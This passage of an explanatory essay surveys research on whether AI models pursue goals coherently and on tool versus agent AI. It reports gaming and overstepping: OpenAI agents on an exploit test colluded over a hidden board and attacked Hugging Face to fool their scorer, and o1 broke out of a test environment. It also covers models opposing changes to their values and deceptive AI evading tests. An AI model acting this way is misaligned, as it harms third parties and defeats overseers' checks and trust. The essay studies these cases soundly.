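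Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and predict harm, and training it so that the agent doesn't exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain. This would help if the network's uncertainty were high where its predictions were unreliable. It would help less with mistakes made with low uncertainty, such as those caused by a change in a word's meaning. He said this version was the most ambitious and might take years. It would also have to compete with agents that companies already sell.

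The 2026 paper doesn't report a trained Scientist AI. In the interview, before the paper came out, Bengio said his team planned to train small prototypes from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. They also planned to adapt larger existing models, which would be much cheaper than training new ones.

The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they wouldn't apply to the adapted models. Those models would start with whatever aims their earlier training had given them, and researchers would have to measure whether the new training made them more honest. Researchers would also want to check that the training didn't make the models less capable, which Bengio said was tricky. His team found that most of the freely available models they tested did worse on standard tests after a little further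 training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

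## Experiments on whether AI models act coherently

Researchers can already study coherence by testing ordinary language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models have more consistent preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models make less consistent mistakes the longer they work on something, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably help. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns the consistency of preferences and the second the consistency of mistakes.

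### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then calculated the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

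They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the percentages. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering, and the predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a gap in utility into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time.

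The test Mazeika and colleagues used isn't trivial, even though Shah showed that some utility function fits any behaviour. Shah's functions can score entire histories, while the ones in this test must give an outcome the same numbers in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the functions against answers they hadn't used for the fitting. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a model with haphazard preferences would fail. The functions' predictions became steadily more accurate as the models got larger.

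The researchers also counted cycles, like the one in the commuter's preferences between the train, the bus and the car. A model that chose at random between each pair would form a cycle among any three outcomes 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

That is a big improvement on chance, but a model could still be exploited. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of 0.5% would mean roughly 100,000 cycles, and a trader would need to find only one.

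The preferences also stayed consistent when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request and relabelled the options. In the two OpenAI models they report on, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

Combining both orders hides one kind of inconsistency. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will choose each outcome half the time, and the method will record it as indifferent. But a model that did this for most pairs would have many cycles, like the coin-tosser, so the largest models can't be doing it very often.

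### From answers to gaps and actions

Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of more complete preferences. Decisiveness is weaker evidence than the cycle count, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate a lack of preference. A result near 50% could mean either exact indifference or a gap in the model's preferences.

The test with the violin and the boat would help, because adding £10 to one option should make an indifferent model choose it but might not sway a model with a preferential gap. Without a test like this, we can't tell whether large models have lost the gaps that Thornley hopes to use to keep AI from resisting shutdown.

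Other parts of the study are closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal. Larger models' ratings of gambles fit expected utility theory better, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average of the utilities they gave to individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chances.

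The researchers also built 20 small scenarios to find out whether models value some things as means to others. In a typical scenario, one situation leads to a good result 70% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. The larger the model, the more its ratings of the starting situations reflected where they led. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion, so the models seem to have relied on what they knew about the world more than on the numbers in the question.

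Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities are somewhat related to what a model does when it isn't choosing between pairs. But saying which painting it would save is very different from acting to save it, and in the remaining cases the model named something it had rated lower.

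### Whether cycles are unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences because of how they produce text. A model gives each possible next word a probability, then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein objects that picking the most likely description of a choice isn't the same as picking the choice with the best expected results.

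He first shows how the problem arises for beliefs. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always outputs its most likely word, it will answer no to A, no to B, and yes to "A or B".

Something similar can happen with preferences, for the same reason that majority votes on the town council can run in a circle. Suppose a model is equally unsure between three rankings of the train, the bus and the car:

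- train, bus, car
- bus, car, train
- car, train, bus

The train beats the bus in two of the three rankings, the bus beats the car in two, and the car beats the train in two. A model that always gave the most likely answer would therefore show the same cycle as the commuter, even though each ranking is consistent on its own.

This shows that a cycle can arise. To reach the stronger claim that cycles must arise, Goldstein assumes that an ideal model is uncertain about which claims about preferences are true, and that its probabilities for sentences reflect the probabilities of what the sentences mean. He also accepts that the result may not apply within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

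The experiments fit a modest version of his argument, since cycles have become rare but haven't disappeared. This weakens his suggestion that people could protect themselves from a dangerous AI by using money pumps to take away its resources. They would have to find the few cycles it had and get it to trade without recognising the pattern.

### Preferences about later

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value money over time, by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various other sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which money delayed by t months is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt, for some constant k. People tend to discount the future in the same way. The curve fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers.

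The researchers emphasise that a hyperbolic curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it can also make preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose k is 0.1, and a model can have $1,000 now or $1,500 in six months:

| When it chooses | Value of the $1,000 | Value of the $1,500 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the first payment | $455 | $536 | Wait for the $1,500 |
| When the first payment is due | $1,000 | $938 | Take the $1,000 |

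A model that kept using this curve would plan to wait for the later sum and then switch to the earlier one, and someone could charge it a fee for each switch. Under exponential discounting, where every month's delay reduces the value by the same percentage, its preference between the two sums would never reverse. So a model can become more consistent in its choices at any given time while fitting a pattern that makes it inconsistent over time. However, this experiment provides no direct evidence of a reversal, because every question compared a later sum with one available immediately.

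In another test, the researchers described futures in which a model's own preferences had flipped. If it preferred the kayak to the parrot, for instance, they might describe a future in which it preferred the parrot. They then measured how much it liked that future compared with the other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences.

This resembles Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill, and it is what we would expect from the standard argument for goal preservation. But rating a future poorly is different from acting to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. In other experiments, some models have acted to prevent changes to their trained values.

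### The hot mess theory

*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from an idea in a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He pointed out that fears about misaligned AI usually assume it will be "supercoherent", pursuing one wrong goal very consistently. But people, the most intelligent creatures we know of, often act inconsistently, undermine their own plans and change their objectives. Very capable AIs may be similar.

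He tested this with a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five others sorted the entries by intelligence, and six more sorted them by coherence. The entries judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

The survey measures opinions, and its question about coherence asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. An entity can have one of these properties without the other. A company with a hundred products has more complicated aims than a corner shop, but its departments needn't be working against one another. It is also unclear what the answers imply about danger. One commenter in an online discussion of the later paper thought that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but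 also far more capable.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg. A scale that always shows 72 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A scale that shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4. Both have the same total error, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

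Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. The researchers expect the error to be mostly bias if a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and mostly variance if its behaviour doesn't fit any goal. They compare failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents.

To measure this, they gave each model the same task at least 30 times. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of freely available models in several sizes. All of these models can write out a line of reasoning before they answer. The tasks were of four main kinds:

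- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected

For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the example questions shown before each test question, so some of the variance reflects how sensitive a model was to those examples. For open-ended safety questions, they converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how far apart those lists were.

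Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers across repeated attempts at one question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest. Still, it suggests that a model's single reply about whether it wants to survive is not reliable evidence of a settled view.

### Longer work and larger models

Across all these kinds of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions a model took. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

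By contrast, giving models larger reasoning budgets so they would think for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore not cause the inconsistency. Models may instead reason at length when they are already confused, and the confusion may cause the inconsistency.

Averaging several answers helped much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. This divided the variance by the size of the group and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 75%, and averaging groups of 32 answers reduces it to about 9%.

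Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for an agent in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again. But an agent could often draft a plan many times and take a vote before acting. So even if individual runs are inconsistent, a system that combines many of them could behave quite consistently, though voting wouldn't remove a mistake that most runs shared.

Error-incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on the easiest MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma3 and Llama3 models also became more accurate with size, but on the hardest MMLU questions error-incoherence tended to rise in Gemma3 and not in Llama3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

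The researchers also ran an experiment with a known goal. They wrote a program that moves in small steps to the lowest point of a mathematical function, then trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate its steps. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

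This is evidence against the idea that training first produces a powerful pursuer of goals and later determines the goal. But the setting was very simple, and every training example pointed to the same goal. Variance also means something different here. The networks always took their most likely step and started from 4,096 different places, so the experiment measured whether they reached the same end from different starting points, not whether they behaved the same way on repeated runs from one starting point.

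### A measure that rises with success

Error-incoherence can increase simply because a model gets better. Suppose a model's code passes a particular SWE-bench test in a share m of its runs, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1 and the average result is m, so:

- total error = 1 − m
- bias² = (1 − m)²
- variance = m(1 − m)
- error-incoherence = m(1 − m) / (1 − m) = m

For a single test, then, error-incoherence is just the pass rate. A model that goes from passing 20% of the time to passing 80% has become much more reliable, and its error-incoherence has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. (If it always passes, it has no error to divide up.)

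For a group of tests, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. The result is an average of the pass rates that gives most weight to the tests the model fails most often. Suppose a small and a large model each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

| Tasks | Model | Pass rates | Overall success | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 80% on 90 tasks, 0% on 10 | 72% | 51% |
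| Easy | Large | 99% on 90 tasks, 0% on 10 | 89% | 8% |
| Hard | Small | 10% on all 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Hard | Large | 50% on all 100 | 50% | 50% |

The large model is better at both kinds of task. On the easy ones, it no longer makes occasional mistakes, so most of its remaining errors are on tasks it always fails, and error-incoherence falls. On the hard ones, it has gone from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding, so error-incoherence rises. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3 and also report that accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their results for larger models could therefore come from ordinary improvement, without any change in how consistently the models pursue goals.

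Multiple-choice questions provide more information because a model can be wrong in several ways. Suppose there are four options, the model picks one each time, and we score it by squared error. If it always makes the same wrong choice when it errs, error-incoherence is again m. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, error-incoherence is (1 + 2m)/3, which is a third even if the model is never right. The main results for these questions use a different error formula, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with squared error.

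Improvement doesn't explain the results on length nearly as well. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, so error-incoherence should have fallen if it were only a pass rate, but it rose. On SWE-bench, where the calculation applies directly, tasks that took more actions also had more failed tests and higher error-incoherence. o3-mini is a partial exception. It fully solved more of the tasks on which it took more actions, and it had the steepest rise in error-incoherence, so success may account for some of that rise.

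Longer attempts at the same question seem to have less predictable results than shorter ones. Average accuracy can't explain this difference either, because it was nearly the same for both. For example, a model's short attempts might always get one question right and another wrong, while its long attempts get each right half the time. Its accuracy would be 50% in both cases, but its error-incoherence would be 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

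### Criticism and replies

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that longer attempts may produce more varied answers because of the questions. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could make almost any of them look plausible. The same would then happen with any reasoner. If that is right, we can learn little from the experiment about what is going on inside the models. It could still be a useful guide to their behaviour, since an AGI would face many problems that require long arguments.

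The most detailed criticism came from RobertM (2026) on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He thought the "Hot Mess" paper's summary emphasised the cases where larger models were more incoherent, although most experiments showed no change or the opposite. Gemma3, for example, became more coherent with size on four of the five groups of questions.

He also objected that the measure counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand has an error-incoherence of almost 100%, though it hardly ever makes a mistake. He saw no reason to believe that such a model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

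In his reply on the forum, Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but said that having the nearly perfect one would be a much better position to be in. He said that if it pursued an unintended goal, it would be unlikely to pursue the same one across copies or over time. On model size, he counted two of three settings, the survey and the downhill walkers, as showing a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. He said the overall relationship was complex and that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors more coherent.

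The survey and the experiment with small networks that move downhill only weakly support a claim about large AI models. As RobertM pointed out, a small network that stalls halfway down the valley has a large bias because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. High bias therefore doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal.

David Johnston, another commenter, gave a better reason to think the measure is relevant. If training leaves a very capable AI with the wrong goal, the AI should usually know the best way to achieve that goal and do it every time, so its failures should be consistent. An AI that is merely confused has no reason to fail consistently. If the errors of very capable models turn out to be mostly variance, that would be some evidence that they aren't competently pursuing the wrong goal. Johnston considered the present evidence extremely weak.

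Even this has exceptions. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent to anyone who scored each throw against a fixed answer. And a model hiding its aims might behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Sohl-Dickstein said that a deceptive AI fits the framework because it consistently brings about an outcome people don't want, which the framework counts as bias. That is true if the test includes the situations in which the AI would act. If a model behaved badly in only one of every 1,000 runs, a test of 30 runs would have a 97% chance of missing the bad behavior.

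The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to produce a system that pursues goals consistently. Hägele and colleagues argued that such systems are extremely rare among all systems that change over time, and that language models have to be trained to act like them. RobertM borrowed a reply from one of Anthropic's models: systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them easily. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said his point was that every useful property takes work. He added that companies work hard to reduce their models' errors but make no real effort to determine whether the remaining errors are consistent.

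Hägele and colleagues write that what companies train for still matters. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. A hospital AGI rewarded for short waiting lists, for example, might become better and better at turning patients away. It would consistently fall far short of what its makers wanted, even though it made almost no errors by the standard of its training.

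One member of the team acknowledged on the forum that parts of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. He also said "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had studied, which was whether errors are consistent across samples. The team revised the paper and its blog post, which now use "error-incoherence". *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this term covers failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

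### Keeping to a task

Neither study directly tests whether a model keeps working towards a goal that someone has given it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities for such a goal, estimating those abilities from smaller parts of the task. For example, if a model completes each of a job's three steps 90% of the time when they are tested separately, it should finish the whole job about 73% of the time. If it finishes only 50% of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities.

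Most of the models fell short in this way, and encouraging them in the instructions made only a moderate difference. The researchers supplied the goal, so they didn't have to guess what the models were aiming for. But this means the experiment measured how well models pursue a goal they are given, not whether the models have goals of their own.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text. The agents may therefore have been imitating their own recent behaviour rather than deciding that another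 goal was better.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences shifted less when they placed their questions inside long records of software work. The utilities of the seven outcomes they checked barely changed across ten points in the text. But the software work was unrelated to the preferences, so it put no pressure on the model to change them. Arike and colleagues applied such pressure deliberately, so their experiment is more relevant to an AGI that has to deal with people and other agents who want different things from it.

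### How both results can be right

If someone asks a model ten times whether it would save a painting or a clock, and it picks the painting eight times, Mazeika and colleagues would record a fairly strong preference for the painting. If this preference fits with the model's others, the two answers for the clock don't count against its coherence, because the utility function allows for some variation. Hägele and colleagues measure this variation between runs, but only when there is a right answer to compare the model's answers with.

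The two groups also had the models do very different amounts of work. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter as the answer. Hägele and colleagues found the highest error-incoherence after long reasoning or many actions. On the easiest questions, they too found that larger models were more consistent. So the same model can, without contradiction, rank a kayak above a parrot in any language and repair the same program differently each time.

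An autonomous AGI would work on long tasks, so the second kind of result is closer to the situation in the fixed-goal claim. But an agent can vary its methods widely without changing its goal. If it repairs a program in ten different ways and the program works every time, it has been consistent about the outcome. Error-incoherence would count only the failed attempts as inconsistency, and it wouldn't show whether they failed because the agent wanted something else or because it lost track of what it was doing.

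Researchers could combine these methods to test whether a model's goals last. They could measure its preferences with many questions before a long task, pressure it to adopt a competing goal, and ask the same questions again afterwards. Comparing the answers would distinguish a change of goal, like the pianist's, from a loss of coherence.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same agent. Goldstein suggests that even if a language model as a whole isn't a coherent agent, we might be able to treat a single conversation as one. That agent would disappear when the conversation ended, and the next conversation would start from the same model without the earlier agent's commitments. Whether the agent's goals outlasted the conversation would depend partly on the software around the model, including what it stored and passed on.

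## How question-answering systems became agents, and what the agents pursued

The software around a language model determines what the model remembers, and it can also turn a system that gives advice into one that acts on it. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could avoid much of the danger from AGI by building systems that only give advice.

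### Karnofsky's tool AI

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky's argument at length. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one to a driver who can ignore it. On his account, a tool and an agent differ only in their second step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Work out which action would do most to raise some quantity | The same |
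| Second step | Explain the result to the user | Carry out the action |

Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky thought they could choose which version to build. He expected AGI to be a tool by default and saw no more reason for it to trick its users than for Google Maps to.

Yudkowsky disagreed. He thinks that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. One difficulty is that explaining a result isn't neutral, because the system has to choose what to mention. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's argument, gives the example of a medical program that has to get rid of a patient's disease. The program predicts that a terrifying report will drive him to suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost, so it prints that report.

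One commenter replied that this program is still built like an agent. They said a tool would work out its answer and its wording separately, and wouldn't choose the wording to bring about the result. But the commenter admitted that the more precisely they defined a tool, the less confident they were that most powerful AIs would be tools.

A tool that answers questions honestly might still recommend that it be given control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the user has, including the AI. If a water company asks for the cheapest way to reduce leaks, the answer may be to let the AI run the valves, because it would do this better than the staff. The tool could give this answer even if it has no goal of gaining control. The company could rule out such plans, but it would then have to accept more leaks.

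Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services offered another alternative to a single powerful agent. It pictured advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Drexler didn't rule out that people would also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as treating the importance of worries about agents as "assumed, not debated". The post argues that anyone who knows how to build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent, whether or not the safe version was made of tools.

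### Why users prefer agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argues in an essay first published in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and would usually prefer not to drive. Someone who asks which shares to buy wants the profit, and the advice may be out of date within seconds.

Keeping a person in charge of the second step also limits the speed of the whole system. If a trader's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only make the process twice as fast, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival without the trader.

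The person may eventually make the results worse as well. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

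Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. That pressure will probably vary by field. In chess, a program gets the result within hours, and nobody is hurt if it loses. A hospital may be willing to pay for a doctor's approval, because the doctor catches some errors and takes responsibility for the rest.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

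Gwern's other reason is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at next.

Suppose a water main has 1,024 sections, one of which is leaking, and a reading at any joint shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream. A system that chooses each reading after seeing the last can start in the middle and halve the possibilities each time, so it needs 10 readings. If someone has to choose the joints in advance, they must include all 1,023 to be sure of finding the leak. Similarly, researchers who adjust a medical trial as results come in can often stop early or concentrate on the treatments that are hardest to tell apart.

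Gwern applies the same idea at many levels. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and when to consult a database. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by refraining from acting, and it can do better when acting helps.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so a developer with a fixed budget can't use it to determine which kind of training will produce the better system. Gwern notes that the agent would first have to learn when acting is unhelpful. One reply to him is that training on fixed data remains the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. On this view, a very large predictor will do most of the thinking even inside an agent.

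Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly. Concentrating on part of a sentence is a choice, but it has no effect outside the computer and gives a system no stake in what happens there. Taking readings from a water main is closer to acting in the world, and running a clinical trial certainly counts as doing so. His argument therefore shows that capable systems need to direct their own search for information. How much that search involves acting in the world depends on the question, and ordinary code could control some of the search, as in the Scientist AI design.

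### What companies built

GPT-3 had learned only to predict text. Gwern had thought the worry that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate one. People write about their plans and carry them out in text, so a model that predicts the text learns to continue the plans. Within weeks of GPT-3's release, someone had connected it to a command line to try to make it work on its own.

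Developers then used reinforcement learning to train their models to complete tasks, and gave them tools such as web browsers and programming environments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this as a business decision, since users want agents. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers intend it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair broken tests.

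Agents' jobs have become much longer. Genewein and colleagues list a case in which an AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a single set of security tests, and many of the agents ran for several days.

Work like this is still expensive, but Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year. A person's time doesn't get cheaper nearly that fast. Suppose a job now needs $400 of computing and $100 of a person's time to check it, so checking is 20% of the cost. After three years of fourfold reductions, the computing would cost $6.25 and checking would be 94% of the total. A company looking for savings would have little left to cut except the checking.

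### Whether the benefits require agents

Genewein and colleagues think capability can in theory be separated from agency, so a superhuman oracle could exist without goals. But they expect the systems with the greatest impact to combine the two, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They add that the longer an agent works without correction, the more it relies on its internal objectives, which makes it more likely to seek things like resources in ways nobody intended.

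They also suggest that a language model answering questions is already a limited kind of agent, whose only action is to produce text. This blurs the distinction they have just drawn. A model's answers affect the world, but the model is an agent in the sense used here only if it chooses its answers for those effects.

Bengio, by contrast, thinks people can get the benefits of advanced AI, especially in science, without building agents. He and Genewein and colleagues could both be right, because they are predicting what people will build and he is describing a possible alternative.

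Whether he is right may depend on the job. A predictor could rank a thousand possible drugs by how likely they are to work, and researchers would still run the trials. They would lose little time by keeping the system out of the laboratory, since the trials take years anyway. Translating a large program is different, because most of the work is running the new version, finding what broke and trying again. A person could run each version and report the results to the predictor, but the job would then take far longer than two weeks.

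The commercial record is good evidence of what customers will pay for, but much weaker evidence that a system must be an agent to be very capable. Companies have not compared their agents with a predictor trained with similar resources, and the prototypes that Bengio planned were small. Even his approach includes agents, which he hopes to build around his predictor.

### Who joined the Hugging Face attack

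OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident provides unusually detailed evidence about what agents pursue. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

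*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to break into a program using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to join the attack.

Some of the 500 agents that didn't join the attack had stopped running before it began, and others arrived late, so they can't all be counted as having declined. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined. These agents had a clear opportunity to join, but they were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, most of which never used the board.

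The investigators quote one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of some private data, and dropped the idea when one objected that this was manipulative. These scruples rarely made much difference. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

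### What the agents were after

Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reported in July that the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answer key. The technology newsletter Platformer also got the motive wrong and corrected the mistake after the investigation.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They soon worked out what answer to submit, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped that Hugging Face held information that would help them fool this check.

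The agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

An AI model labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
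| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels, which the investigators didn't have time to check carefully, complicate the claim in *Math for AI safety* that the agents got their goal from another AI agent. The idea of attacking Hugging Face did spread from one agent to others, and some received direct orders. But most seem to have adopted the attack as an instrumental goal, because they thought it would help with something they were already trying to do.

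The behaviour of one agent that coordinated much of the cheating supports this. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have reached the end of its run.

### A lasting goal or zeal for the task

A commenter on Cotra's personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This fits much of the evidence if "task" means getting a passing score. The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many discussed this rule while planning how to get around it. An agent trying to complete the task as its makers described it would have reported that the task was impossible.

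Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did either. Some agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk wrecking them, so that others could learn about the scorer. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing if it continues and no chance if it stops, but stopping has a 1% chance of enabling 300 others to pass. An agent that cares only about its own score should continue, but one that cares equally about everyone's score should stop, because stopping yields three expected passes instead of 0.02.

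Several agents reasoned roughly in the second way. One had plenty of time left but believed it had already spoiled its chances, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others were less generous. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments later cancelled its own version because it thought the risk to its score was too high and the information not worth much.

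In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) takes the incident as evidence of a culture of cooperation in which AI systems can collectively alter their own goals, and also points to the self-sacrifice. What the agents read on the board certainly changed their plans, but it may not have changed any final goal, because they may have been inclined to help one another from the start. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

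In *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, Breunig (2026) objects that press coverage exaggerated the models' agency and hid what people had done. Companies deliberately train models to keep going, which also makes them good at hacking. OpenAI itself called the model behind about 95% of the agents the "highly-persistent internal model". Breunig isn't surprised that such a model kept going when its task turned out to be impossible. But training a model to be persistent doesn't determine what it will persist in, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend what happened.

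There is little evidence of a lasting goal. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a longer time allowance, and the newcomer continued its work. In that sense the project outlived the agent, because the board preserved what the agent's memory would have lost. But the newcomer had received the same task, so it would have had a similar aim without the notes.

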